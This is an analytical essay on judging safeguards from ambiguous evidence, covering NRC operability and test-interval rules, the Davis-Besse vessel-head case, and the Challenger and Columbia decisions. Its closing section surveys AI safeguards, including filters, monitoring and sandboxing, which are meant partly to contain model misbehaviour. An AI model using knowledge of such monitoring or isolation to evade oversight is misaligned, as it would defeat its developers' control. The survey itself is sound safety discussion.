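They could have asked what else would be true if their explanations were right. If debris was the problem, clearing the vent should have produced a steady stream. On the Deepwater Horizon, the bladder effect would have put pressure in both the drill pipe and the kill line, but the kill line had none. The crew treated that reading as a passed test, although it contradicted their explanation. Likewise, if the judgement about the overdue test is right, the equipment should pass with its usual margin at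 the next shutdown.

Earthquake resistance is harder to test, but PG&E had qualified some of its equipment on a shaking table, and engineers could test a spare at the higher level of shaking. They can also check a change of method by calculation. Peck noted that PG&E's 2014 study gave the Hosgri fault a length of 171 km, up from 145 km in the 1977 evaluation, yet predicted weaker shaking because it used new equations. The new equations may well be better. Applying them to the old fault length would show how much of the reduction came from the equations alone.

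The supporting evidence should also be independent of the result in dispute. The kill line was a poor check on the drill pipe because a blockage could make it read zero whether or not the well was leaking. The Hosgri evaluation was better in this respect because engineers had completed it decades before anyone knew about the Shoreline fault. However, even independently produced evidence can mislead if engineers select it for its result, and PG&E chose to rely on the Hosgri evaluation after its staff had indicated, according to Peck, that the new ground motions were too high to show operability with the licence's method.

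Somebody who doesn't benefit from the answer should review the judgement. BP's well site leaders were responsible for finishing the well, and the chief counsel found that a recent reorganisation at BP appeared to have affected decisions in the weeks before the blowout. One message from that period included the question "What is my authority?" The well site leaders could easily have checked the bladder effect explanation by calling an engineer on shore who had no responsibility for the schedule.

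The review of Peck's dissent had limited independence. The NRC asked the director of the office whose position Peck disputed to decide the case, and the director appointed a panel of three to advise him. Peck warned that a proposed member worked in the same division as a specialist who had largely shaped the office's position. The NRC appointed someone else from that division, and Peck asked that the specialist have no input. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, a dissenter can nominate one panel member, but the panel must have at least three, so the nominee can always be outvoted. This prevents dissenters from choosing their own judges, but it doesn't prevent the office they are challenging from doing so.

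## Caution built into the rules, and its limits

When the evidence about a safeguard is ambiguous, whoever decides has to risk one of two mistakes: stopping the plant for nothing, or running it without a protection. The NRC has settled some of these choices in advance, mostly by accepting the needless stop. Its clearest cautious rules are these:

- An operability determination assumes that the accident happens, so nobody can defend a doubtful pump by arguing that the pipe break it responds to is very unlikely.
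- Staff attribute unexplained test data to the pump or valve, which prevents them from keeping it in service on the theory that the gauge was wrong.
- A reading outside the test code's limits counts as a failure even if the accident analysis would tolerate it. If the code limit is 540 gallons a minute and the analysis needs only 500, a pump that delivers 530 is inoperable until engineers justify a new limit.
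- Staff may normally recalibrate the instruments and repeat a failed test only after they declare the equipment inoperable.
- Operators may not count on manual action in place of the automatic protection of a safety limit.

The rules on test results usually disrupt a plant less than they seem to, because declaring equipment inoperable normally starts a completion time, not an immediate shutdown. Suppose a pump with a 72-hour completion time fails a test, and staff need five hours to find a faulty gauge, recalibrate it and run the test again. The plant has used five of its 72 hours and has kept running. If staff could look for the faulty gauge before declaring the pump inoperable, the 72-hour limit would not apply to the search, which could go on for days. The rules are more disruptive where the completion time is only an hour, since a false alarm can then start a shutdown.

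The rule on manual action has a narrower scope than the others. Federal regulation requires automatic devices to correct an abnormal situation before the plant exceeds a safety limit, and the NRC does not accept manual action as a substitute. For other safety functions, a person may temporarily do the work of an automatic device, but the plant must first write procedures and train its staff. It must also consider whether the person would recognise the signal, reach the controls in time and cope with any heat or radiation on the way.

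In its 2012 guide for inspectors, the NRC wrote that it did not generally expect such substitutions to succeed. It described several plants that had connected the tank holding their emergency cooling water to a purification system not built to survive an earthquake. Some may have relied on workers to close the valve between the two after the shaking started. The plants had not analysed what would happen if the purification system failed and had not declared the tank inoperable.

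### Why an unlikely accident doesn't excuse a broken safeguard

A simple decision model shows how much the first rule matters. Let p be the chance, given the evidence, that a safeguard has failed. Let C1 be the cost of a needless shutdown and C2 the cost of missing a real failure. Declaring the safeguard failed has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, because the declaration is a mistake only if the safeguard works. Declaring it operable has an expected cost of p × C2. The plant should therefore declare a failure when

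p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Suppose C1 is 1 and C2 is 100,000, measured, as the rule requires, by assuming that the accident happens. The threshold is then 1/100,001, so even a slight suspicion is enough to declare a failure. Now suppose analysts may multiply C2 by the chance of an accident before the next test, which they put at 1 in 100,000. C2 falls to 1 and the threshold rises to one half, so the plant could keep running on a safeguard only slightly more likely to work than not.

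These figures are only illustrative, since the NRC uses no such number, and it couldn't apply the stricter threshold literally. A plant would need about 300,000 consecutive passes to show with 95% confidence that a diesel generator's failure probability is below 1 in 100,000, so no generator could ever be declared operable. The reasonable assurance standard must therefore require much less evidence.

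The expected harm from a broken safeguard does depend on how likely the accident is, so an economist might consider the discounted calculation correct. The NRC's answer is that the definition of operability "inherently assumes that the event occurs". That argument rests on wording, but the rule also has practical justifications. Nearly all the accidents that safeguards exist for are rare, so exempting rare accidents would excuse nearly every broken safeguard. The discounted threshold also depends heavily on the chance of an accident, which is hard to check. If the real chance were 1 in 1,000, the threshold would be about 1%, not 50%.

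The assumption covers only the accidents in the plant's design basis, and it combines two of them only where the licensing basis does. This is partly why Peck cared that one of Diablo Canyon's earthquake evaluations included the forces from a reactor accident and the other did not.

The improbability of an accident can't make a failed safeguard operable. Plants may still use risk estimates when deciding how quickly to determine operability and correct the fault. The NRC also lets plants use these estimates to set test intervals and completion times, which limit how long a plant may run without the safeguard.

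### Late tests and missed tests

The presumption of operability is the most important lenient rule because it allows equipment to stay in service without new proof. Two provisions of the standard specifications extend the presumption when a test is late.

Surveillance requirement 3.0.2 lets a plant wait up to 1.25 times the stated interval between tests. Staff can do a check due every 12 hours after 15 hours, and a test due every 18 months after 22.5 months. The extension doesn't apply to tests that the licence requires only once, and the NRC says in its explanatory text that plants should not use it repeatedly "merely as an operational convenience".

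But the NRC has also lengthened the intervals themselves to suit plant schedules. Its *Changes in Technical Specification Surveillance Intervals to Accommodate a 24-Month Fuel Cycle* (1991) gave plants that refuel every two years a way to change 18-month tests to 24-month tests. With the 25% extension, the longest time allowed between these tests rises from 22.5 months to 30. For a valve with two latent failures per million hours, the chance that it has failed by the end of that time rises from about 3.3% to 4.4%.

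Surveillance requirement 3.0.3 covers missed tests, and the NRC has relaxed it considerably since the 1980s. Plants had been shutting down because staff overlooked a test, even though there was no sign that anything was broken. The NRC's *Sections 3.0 and 4.0 of the Standard Technical Specifications* (1987) called it "overly conservative" to assume that untested equipment was inoperable, because the vast majority of tests show that equipment works. It offered plants up to 24 hours to do a missed test when the completion time was shorter than that. The standard specifications later allowed 24 hours or the test interval, whichever was less.

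*Forwarding of TSTFs* (Davis, 2000), a letter from NEI to the NRC, enclosed an industry proposal to change "less" to "longer" and require a risk evaluation for any delay of more than 24 hours. The current rule follows the proposal but uses the word "greater". For a test required every 18 months, the change raised the maximum delay from one day to 18 months.

The delay also starts when staff discover the omission, not when the test was due. If they overlook an 18-month test and notice a month after the 22.5-month limit, they could have up to 18 more months to do it, or 41.5 months since the last test. By then the chance that the same valve has failed is about 6%, compared with 2.6% at 18 months. A delay that long should be unusual, because the proposal expected plants to do the test at the first reasonable opportunity. The rule does not cover equipment that staff already know would fail.

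Some evidence supported the proposal. The industry searched 11,393 event reports from 1995 to 1998 and found 170 about missed tests. When plants later did these tests, the equipment failed in 12 cases. All 12 involved tests that nobody had ever performed on that equipment, so the industry found no case of equipment failing a routine test that staff had missed.

That is good support for the rule, although the sample is small. At most 158 of the reports concerned routine tests, and 158 passes would support a failure probability below about 2% at 95% confidence. That bound would be higher if some of the 158 were also first-time tests. The search also left out missed tests that plants never noticed.

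The 12 failures are a stronger argument for keeping first-time tests out of the allowance. A first-time test can reveal a design mistake that has been there since construction, and there is no earlier pass as evidence that the equipment works. However, a later amendment extended the allowance, in certain circumstances, to tests that a plant has never performed. The NRC tells inspectors that a plant that has not adopted the amendment cannot use the allowance for such tests.

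Plants have sometimes read the rules on test dates more generously than the NRC intended. At the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, the system that shows the positions of the control rods failed just after staff had tested the rods. If a rod had no position reading, the specifications required operators to declare it inoperable and insert it fully within three hours. According to the NRC, the operators thought they could wait until the next 24-hour test was due. They treated the recent pass as valid until then, despite new evidence of a problem.

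### Running with less protection

Another lenient rule lets a plant run for a limited time on one of two redundant trains. The NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors contain similar allowances. If the shock absorbers that restrain a system's pipes are out of order, the plant may treat the system as still meeting its limiting condition for 72 hours, or for 12 hours if the fault affects more than one train. If a protective barrier is missing, the plant may do so for up to 30 days, provided at least one train is operable and has its own barriers. In both cases the plant must assess and manage the risk.

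These allowances are a compromise in the dispute over missing tornado protection. The industry paper proposed treating the missing protection as a design deficiency, whereas the barrier rule gives a plant up to 30 days to restore it. The rule lets the plant rely on a tornado being unlikely in any given month, but only for that limited time.

Some plants have chosen the time limit that suited them. At River Bend in Louisiana, a faulty valve caused unequal flow in the system that circulates water through the reactor. The specifications gave the operators one hour to cut power below 77.6% and two hours to shut down the affected loop. Instead, they applied only a condition that allowed 12 hours to shut down the plant, and kept the reactor at full power for about four and a half hours until the valve was back in service. The NRC found a violation. It also tells plants not to declare working equipment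 inoperable just to use a convenient time limit. Perry, in Ohio, used such a condition nine times in six days to cut power to valves that would otherwise close automatically.

A plant that is about to exceed the time limit can ask the NRC not to enforce it. The NRC's *Notice of Enforcement Discretion* explains that nobody can foresee every situation that might arise over the life of a plant. The agency may therefore choose not to enforce a licence condition for a while if the plant meets specific safety criteria. The plant is still out of compliance during that time, and the NRC's decision doesn't make the equipment operable.

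The current chapter limits enforcement discretion to unexpected, temporary problems in which compliance might cause an unnecessary shutdown, delay a start-up with no benefit to safety, or require a test inappropriate for the plant's condition. It also allows discretion when a shutdown during a storm, pandemic or attack could further weaken a struggling electricity grid. If there is time, the owner should apply for a licence amendment instead.

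Lochbaum criticises much of the NRC's decision-making but says this process yields "a formal, highly-structured, reasoned analysis". According to Davis, the NRC processed more than ten such notices for missed tests between 1996 and 2000. It granted them because the equipment had a good record and would probably pass, and because extensions were short for tests that staff could do with the reactor running. The industry successfully argued that the same reasons justified a general allowance.

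### Aircraft with broken equipment

Airlines make a similar decision when something breaks between flights. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, approves a master minimum equipment list for each type of aircraft. Each airline then writes its own list, which can be stricter but not looser. An aircraft may depart with a listed item out of order if the airline meets the conditions for that item, such as a limit on altitude or a ban on flying into icy weather.

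Most items on the list fall into a category with a fixed repair deadline, not counting the day on which the crew or mechanics found the fault:

| Category | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|
| A | set individually for each item |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

Experts decide in advance how long each aircraft fault can wait, as they do in a nuclear licence, so a crew under pressure to depart doesn't have to. Everything an aircraft needs for safe flight has to work unless the minimum equipment list allows it to be broken. A reactor's technical specifications instead list what must work, and most of its components have no limiting condition of their own.

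Grounding an aircraft is also a much simpler precaution than shutting down a reactor. A parked aircraft can wait safely for a spare part, so a needless cancellation costs money and causes inconvenience but creates almost no danger. A reactor with a broken safeguard is more like an aircraft already in the air, because shutting it down involves changes in power, temperature and pressure, and its fuel still needs cooling afterwards.

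### The argument about needless shutdowns

The industry's main objection to cautious rules is that a shutdown has risks of its own. Davis points out that moving from full power to shutdown increases the risk, and that the tests themselves can do harm. In the decision model, C1 therefore includes some danger as well as lost revenue. If shutting down to do an overdue test added a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, and running until the next planned outage added one in ten million, shutting down would be less safe than waiting.

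This argument is sound when the numbers support it. It is weaker when a planned outage is near, because the plant would only be shutting down earlier than planned. The owner, who saves money by keeping the plant running, also usually calculates both numbers.

The NRC has responded by letting plants use risk models to set some of their time limits. In one example from the NRC's standard specifications, a failed subsystem has an ordinary completion time of seven days. A plant in the risk-informed programme can calculate a longer one, up to 30 days. If something else breaks in the meantime, staff must recalculate within 12 hours, or within the ordinary completion time if that is shorter. If the new limit has already passed, the plant must start shutting down, reaching hot standby within six hours and cold shutdown within 36.

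Recalculating with a risk model can make this system more cautious than a fixed limit when two minor faults are serious in combination, because ordinary completion times mostly treat each fault separately. The 30-day cap is useful because the model may be wrong, for example by omitting a failure that nobody has thought of.

Plants also use risk models to lengthen test intervals. For equipment that the model covers only roughly, Nguyen and Kitzmiller describe a simplified calculation that deliberately overstates the risk. The longer interval passes if it adds less than 1 in 10 million per year to the frequency of core damage and less than 1 in 100 million per year to the frequency of large, early releases. Plants must also consider the combined effect of all their changes, because many small increases could add up to a significant one.

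The sensitivity check offers limited protection against an optimistic estimate of the equipment's failure probability. Analysts triple the estimate to see whether the result still meets the limits. Even if it doesn't, the plant may go ahead if the original estimate met them and an expert panel finds other reasons for confidence.

Longer intervals also produce evidence more slowly. A group of ten similar valves, each tested every 18 months, would take about nine years to produce the 59 straight passes that support a failure probability below 5%. With tests every 36 months, it would take about 18 years, so the plant would need longer to discover an error in the estimate behind the change. The two allowances for late tests also grow with the interval. A 36-month test is not overdue until 45 months have passed, and the delay allowed after a missed test can be up to 36 months.

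The industry has continued to ask for more flexibility. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Transmittal of TSTF-IG-20-02* (2020) sent the NRC guidance on one-time changes to a test's interval, which let a plant lawfully postpone a test before it becomes overdue. The Task Force's *Expand the Applicability of the Surveillance Frequency Control Program (SFCP)* (2022) proposed to bring more tests under the plants' control and listed the benefit as "Allows Less Stringent Testing".

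Risk estimates don't always favour the plant. Lochbaum recalls that the utility Duke asked for two more years to meet a fire-protection standard. The NRC refused because the estimated added risk was about four times its limit for a plant with very low total risk, and 40 times its limit for a high-risk plant. Without an estimate, Duke might have got its extension by saying that fires were rare.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

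The NRC's recent reforms have changed how inspectors treat the problems they find, but not the operability rules. The 2019 chapter was still in force on 28 August 2026, according to the NRC's contents list.

Congress asked for more risk-informed oversight in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, and an executive order of May 2025 directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reduce "unnecessary burdens" while remaining responsive to credible risks. *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises plant owners, describes the new screening rules that took effect on 18 May 2026. They apply when a plant has failed to meet a requirement and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. If the problem is "minor", it is no longer an inspection finding and inspectors do not evaluate it further. Otherwise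 it becomes a finding, rated by colour from green (least serious) to red (most serious).

A problem with an accident-mitigating system now counts as minor if the system stayed operable and could still perform its function in the plant's risk model. If the plant needed repairs, temporary measures, revised procedures or a new analysis to reach that conclusion, the problem is a green finding. A fault lasting between 24 hours and 14 days in equipment designed specifically for earthquakes, floods or severe weather is also green. A steam generator leak can be green even if it exceeded the licence's limit and forced a shutdown, as long as the tubes stayed strong enough and the leakage would have been tolerable in an accident. Exceeding that cautious limit still requires a shutdown, but it now has less bearing on how seriously the NRC will judge the plant.

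Morgan Lewis expects the new rules to make screening more consistent and to save effort on low-risk problems, and clear criteria could well do both. When NRC staff disagree about a screening result, a review board now considers the case, subject to approval by a director at headquarters.

The reform gives plants another reason to prefer the answer "operable", since that answer now affects whether there is a finding at all. It may also discourage thorough work, because a plant that relies on the presumption of operability could end up with a minor problem, while one that does a new analysis to make sure could receive a green finding for the same fault. The distinction has some logic, because needing a new analysis suggests that the fault used up real margin. But it depends on inspectors noticing when a plant should have done the analysis and didn't.

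The NRC now requires its inspectors to do fewer operability reviews. In January 2026 its inspection procedure called for at least 15 a year at a site with one reactor and 19 at a site with two. The version in force since July lowered these minimums to 13 and 17. The budget for a single-reactor site is still 87 to 113 hours, so inspectors could examine each case more closely if they use all of it.

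Critics have complained for decades that the NRC tolerates known faults for too long. In 1997 the General Accounting Office criticized the agency for, among other things, failing to get plants to fix known safety problems promptly, as Lochbaum notes. The reformed rules still require plants to correct minor problems, but a plant that is slow to do so now has less reason to fear that they will count against it.

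## Who has to prove that a system is safe or unsafe

The party with the burden of proof has to produce the evidence, and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how much evidence that party needs. When the NRC requires an owner to show with reasonable assurance that a pump works, the burden is on the owner and the standard is reasonable assurance.

Suppose the standard is 95% certainty, and the evidence puts the chance that a pump works at 80%. The pump comes out of service if the owner has to prove that it works, but stays in service if an inspector has to prove that it doesn't, because the evidence is too weak to prove either. At this standard, the burden of proof determines the outcome whenever the chance is between 5% and 95%. With a standard of just over 50%, it would determine the outcome in almost no cases. The burden therefore matters most when the standard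 is high, as it usually is for safety.

Under the presumption of operability, the owner must prove that a system is operable once contrary evidence appears. The burden of proof can also shift without anyone openly deciding to shift it. The NRC's critics believe this happened in 2001 at Davis-Besse, a pressurized-water reactor in Ohio.

### Cracks at similar reactors

Davis-Besse had 69 metal tubes, called nozzles, passing through its vessel head, the six-inch-thick steel cap on the reactor vessel. Most guided control rods. A crack along a nozzle's length leaks slowly, but a crack around its circumference is more dangerous because reactor pressure could eject the nozzle and leave a hole through which cooling water would escape.

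*Davis-Besse* (Arora, 2013) reproduces a December 2002 report by the NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, that describes what happened next. Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators found cracked nozzles at four reactors, including circumferential cracks at two. In August the NRC sent a bulletin to the owners of all 69 pressurized-water reactors. It suggested that owners of the 12 reactors at greatest risk inspect the nozzles by 31 December. Owners who wanted to wait had to explain why their plants would still meet the regulations, so the burden of proof was on them.

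By mid-November, Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 without an agreed date. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling outage on 30 March 2002. The company submitted photographs of the vessel head from its last three refuelling outages, but NRC staff found them too poor to justify a delay. FirstEnergy itself estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracks.

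### The draft order and the compromise

On 16 November, the director of the NRC's reactor office forwarded a draft order requiring FirstEnergy to shut the plant by 31 December or show reasonable assurance that the nozzles had no significant defects. The NRC's lawyers had no legal objection, and the draft reached the commissioners on 21 November.

The commissioners' assistants asked why the plant could run safely on 31 December but not a few days later. The staff had no good answer, because they had chosen the date to give plants time to book scarce inspectors and equipment. They had drafted the order because FirstEnergy had not shown that the plant was safe, but they had to defend the deadline as if they had claimed the danger would begin that day.

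On 27 November, a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy about the order and asked what the company could offer instead. FirstEnergy proposed to shut down the reactor on 16 February, lower its water temperature from 605°F to 598°F, and dedicate an operator to the emergency response, among other measures. The NRC later learned that this operator would also have regular duties.

About a dozen NRC staff met the next day to consider the offer. In a first show of hands, three favoured issuing the order. The manager then asked whether they thought the plant would eject a nozzle, or have another serious accident, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that an ejection was unlikely, and the NRC dropped the order.

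The two votes placed the burden of proof differently. In the first, on whether to accept FirstEnergy's offer, staff had to decide whether the company had made its case. In the second, anyone who still wanted a shutdown had to predict an accident. Steven Long, an NRC risk analyst, was one of the three. In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision*, Long (2003) denied that his answer to the second question meant he had no significant safety concern. He added that in the first vote the managers, who were in the majority, opposed the order, while the technical reviewers supported it.

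### The cavity in the vessel head

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February 2002 and found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Nine of the cracks went through the nozzle wall, but the only circumferential one did not. During repairs in March, workers found a cavity about five inches long and four to five inches wide in the vessel head beside one nozzle.

Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to control the nuclear reaction, had leaked out and eaten through the full six inches of steel. Only the stainless steel lining remained, about three-eighths of an inch thick. It was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, and it had started to bulge and crack. The General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports the NRC's preliminary estimate that the head would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

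### Did the NRC demand absolute proof?

The Inspector General concluded that the NRC "appears to have informally established an unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof" before it would shut down a plant. This finding implies that the burden of proof had moved from the owner to the NRC's staff, and that the standard had risen from reasonable assurance to certainty.

The finding relied largely on interviews. Many staff said they were unwilling to act without absolute proof of a violation. The director said he had lacked a regulatory basis for the order, although the draft prepared for his signature stated one and nobody else interviewed shared his concern. Another official said the agency tried to make sure it would win in court. The worry about court was unnecessary, because FirstEnergy's president said he would have shut the plant after a telephone call from the NRC.

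Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected the finding on behalf of the commissioners. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, Meserve (2003) wrote that the staff needed a proven leak only to charge the plant with violating its technical specifications. The draft order was based instead on a lack of reasonable assurance. He had "no doubt" that the NRC would have issued it if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. He conceded that the staff, who took a year to document their reasons, should have done so sooner.

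Meserve was describing what the law required, and the Inspector General was describing what staff said they would do, so both accounts could be true. The agency couldn't produce an attendance list or any notes from the decisive meeting.

The NRC believed it needed proof of a leak to order a shutdown, but could get that proof only by shutting the plant, which GAO called a "Catch-22". It had no specific guidance on closing a plant that complied with the rules but might be dangerous, or on how good the evidence had to be. In its 28 years, it had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep. In comments on a draft of GAO's report, NRC (2004) replied that its guidance was sufficient in the vast majority of situations and that the legal basis had not been the obstacle.

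### The disputed risk estimate

NRC staff put the chance that a nozzle failure would cause a serious loss of cooling water at 1 in 50 per year. FirstEnergy put the chance that such a loss would damage the reactor core at 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year, or about 1 in 18,500

Under its guidance for licence changes, the NRC would generally refuse a change that added more than 1 in 100,000 per year. GAO compared the two annual figures and found the risk more than five times too high. The NRC replied that nobody had proposed running the plant for a whole year. It averaged the extra seven weeks of risk over the year and got about 5 in a million, which is within the guideline. (Multiplying the annual figure by 47/365 gives 7 in a million, also within it.)

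Averaging is reasonable for a temporary condition, but it doesn't settle the dispute. GAO pointed to separate guidance on relaxing technical specifications, with a suggested limit of 1 in 2 million on the total added probability. The NRC's estimate was ten times that limit. The campaign group NIRS quotes a status report of 30 November 2001 in which the NRC accepted that the figures could be "above the normally accepted guidelines" but denied that the risk was undue.

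Long objected that the risk began before 1 January. By the same calculation, the 150 days between the bulletin and 31 December added about 22 in a million to the risk, so the guideline could not justify even the original deadline. FirstEnergy's assessment also covered only 65 of the 69 nozzles. It left out the nozzle that developed a circumferential crack and the two with cavities beside them, and it did not account for serious corrosion of the vessel head.

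Gaps in the evidence like these hurt whichever side has the burden of proof. If FirstEnergy had to prove that the plant was safe, it would have had to fill them. The NRC's staff could not have used them as proof if it was up to the staff to show that the plant was dangerous.

### The argument for closing the plant

The case for the order needs these premises:

1. The plant was probably leaking through cracked nozzles.
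2. Nobody had shown that the danger would remain acceptably small until a later inspection.
3. Only a shutdown and inspection could provide the missing evidence.
4. The owner had the burden of proof and had not given reasonable assurance.
5. An inspection by 31 December was worth its cost.

The evidence for a leak came mainly from the six similar reactors, all of which had cracked. If each reactor had the same independent chance of cracking, this result supports a chance above 61% at 95% confidence. If every value of that chance had seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance for the seventh reactor would be 7/8, or about 88%. The best objection is that nobody had found a leak at Davis-Besse itself, and the NRC presumes that a plant complies with its ban on such leaks until somebody finds one. Long accepted this presumption for charging a plant with a violation. But he argued persuasively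 that an order to inspect is a request for information, so it would be circular to require that information before issuing the order.

The danger is harder to establish. Even the dissenters thought an ejection unlikely, and at 1 in 50 per year, the chance over 47 days was about 1 in 390. Nozzles that had cracked elsewhere had kept considerable strength. These facts are the best objection to the whole argument, but federal regulation requires an "extremely low probability" that the boundary holding the reactor's coolant will leak abnormally or rupture, and 1 in 50 per year is hard to describe that way. The NRC later wrote that FirstEnergy did not have to show strict conformance with this requirement. Long considered this an unannounced relaxation of the rules.

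FirstEnergy could argue against the need for an inspection because it had already examined the vessel head three times. The NRC also understood that workers had tried to clean the head, and leaks onto the heads of the six similar reactors had left only small, dry deposits. However, the required inspections left the insulation above the head in place, so inspectors could not see every nozzle. Workers eventually removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head.

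The commissioners' assistants' question also applies to the claim that FirstEnergy had failed to give reasonable assurance. If assurance was missing on 1 January, it was also missing in August, when the NRC let the plant keep running. This is a good objection to treating 31 December as technically significant. But a regulator can set a deadline for evidence for practical reasons, and it doesn't have to be the day the plant becomes dangerous.

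A December shutdown might have left the reactor idle for weeks, because FirstEnergy could not get replacement fuel before February and one NRC engineer thought there were only two sets of suitable inspection equipment in the country. The NRC also points out that a shutdown then would have revealed the same corrosion. But a reactor in cold shutdown is not under full pressure, so even sitting idle would have removed most of the danger of an ejection.

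The argument supports an order to inspect much better than it supports a claim that the plant was about to have an accident. FirstEnergy had not met the burden of proof that the NRC gave it in August, and promising to shut the plant down in February did not provide the missing evidence about the nozzles.

### Two Space Shuttle decisions

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, faced a similar reversal of the burden of proof on 27 January 1986. Forecasters expected unusually cold weather for Challenger's launch the next morning, and the engineers feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints. In a teleconference with NASA, they advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled the engineers and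 approved the launch. A joint failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly told the presidential commission investigating the Challenger accident that he and his fellow engineers had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. In its 1986 report, the commission called the decision-making process flawed and concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at NASA's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

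The engineers who opposed launching Challenger had stronger evidence than they presented. They concentrated on flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four colder flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones is about 0.3%. This evidence still couldn't prove that the next launch would fail, since all seven damaged flights had returned safely.

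In January 2003, a piece of foam insulation struck Columbia's left wing shortly after launch. Engineers assessing the damage sought images of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but NASA managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report described the engineers as "having to prove that the situation was unsafe", when the usual requirement is to prove that it is safe. They needed the images to prove it was unsafe, just as the NRC's staff needed an inspection. Taking pictures would have cost far less than cancelling a launch or closing a reactor, so the engineers should have needed much less evidence to get them.

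### Hindsight and harmless doubts

Investigators examined these decisions because something had gone badly wrong. Nobody has a comparable list of cases in which engineers objected, managers overruled them and nothing happened, but there are probably many. Foam had come off on about 80% of the Shuttle flights for which there were usable images. NRC officials told GAO that they made about 1,500 licensing decisions a year by the process they had used for Davis-Besse. Six of the 12 high-risk reactors had reported inspection results by mid-November 2001, and none of those six had cracks that posed an immediate danger. Most of the equipment in the industry's survey of missed tests also turned out to work.

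The outcome is a poor guide to the quality of a single decision. If the chance of an ejection was 1 in 390, 389 of every 390 such delays would end without one, whether or not the risk was acceptable.

Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by corrosion that the staff did not know about. His objection is partly fair, because the NRC had concluded from some analyses that corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten a vessel head. But GAO's consultants thought the NRC should have anticipated the corrosion, since French plants had experienced it and a 1994 NRC memo had recognised the possibility. Meserve also used hindsight himself when he cited the later inspection as proof that the staff had judged the cracks correctly.

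The criticism of how the NRC decided doesn't depend on the cavity, because by November 2001 staff already knew about the six cracked reactors and the poor photographs, and three staff members had voted for the order.

### Keeping the burden where the rules put it

Limits set in advance can help if they cover missing evidence as well as known faults. Davis-Besse's specifications gave operators 30 hours to shut the plant down completely after identifying a leak in the coolant boundary. But FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute, far below the 1 gallon a minute allowed from unidentified sources. A rule that no reactor of this type could run past a certain date without a full inspection would have required FirstEnergy to seek an exemption to keep running. Similarly, NASA had no launch rule on the temperature of the booster joints,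 so Thiokol's engineers had to defend a new limit the night before the launch.

No set of limits will cover every case, and in the remaining cases a named person should have to decide whether the owner has met its burden of proof. The director of the NRC's reactor office had the authority to sign the order, but he relied on a meeting where the staff had answered a different question. If he had been required to sign a statement that FirstEnergy had shown reasonable assurance, he could not simply have relied on the staff's belief that an accident was unlikely. The person deciding also has to hear the objections. The officials with final authority over Challenger's launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had opposed it.

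GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for shutdown decisions, including how much weight to give each factor and standards for the quality of evidence. In 2005 the NRC adopted a procedure for urgent issues that its other processes don't cover. It approved the fifth revision, *Integrated Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Process for Emergent Issues*, in March 2020. According to GAO, the procedure emphasises documenting the analysis and its uncertainties. GAO closed its recommendation as implemented, although its summary of the procedure mentions neither fixed weights nor a standard for evidence.

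Dissent should go on the record even when the dissenter doesn't make a formal complaint. The three NRC staff who voted for the order told the director that they did not feel strongly enough to file a complaint, and the agency kept no record of how anyone voted. Long set out his reasons to the commissioners 15 months later, when everyone knew about the cavity. If staff wrote down each objection at the time, with a checkable prediction, the NRC could eventually count how often overruled objections turn out to be right.

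## What tests of an AI safeguard can show

The developer of an AI model has much the same problem as the owner of a standby diesel generator. Developers have judged that some of their recent models could help a user make weapons or break into computers, and they rely on safeguards to block that help. Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge from tests whether its safeguards would hold up against someone intent on harm.

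### Kinds of AI safeguard

Developers usually combine several safeguards:

- *Refusal training* teaches the model to turn down harmful requests.
- *Filters*, or classifiers, are separate programs that check requests before the model answers them and check answers before the user sees them.
- *Monitoring* looks for suspicious patterns in a user's requests or a model's actions, so that the developer can ban an account or stop a task.
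- *Limits on access* reserve the riskiest abilities for customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.
- *Isolation*, or sandboxing, confines a model to a closed computing environment so that its actions can't affect outside systems.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by removing it from the training data. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) includes this approach in its list, which comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The taxonomy does not recommend an ideal combination of mitigations, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

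Most of these safeguards protect against misuse by users, but isolation and some monitoring protect against misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes isolating a model during research, monitoring it closely once staff use it internally, and protecting against both misuse and misbehaviour after public release.

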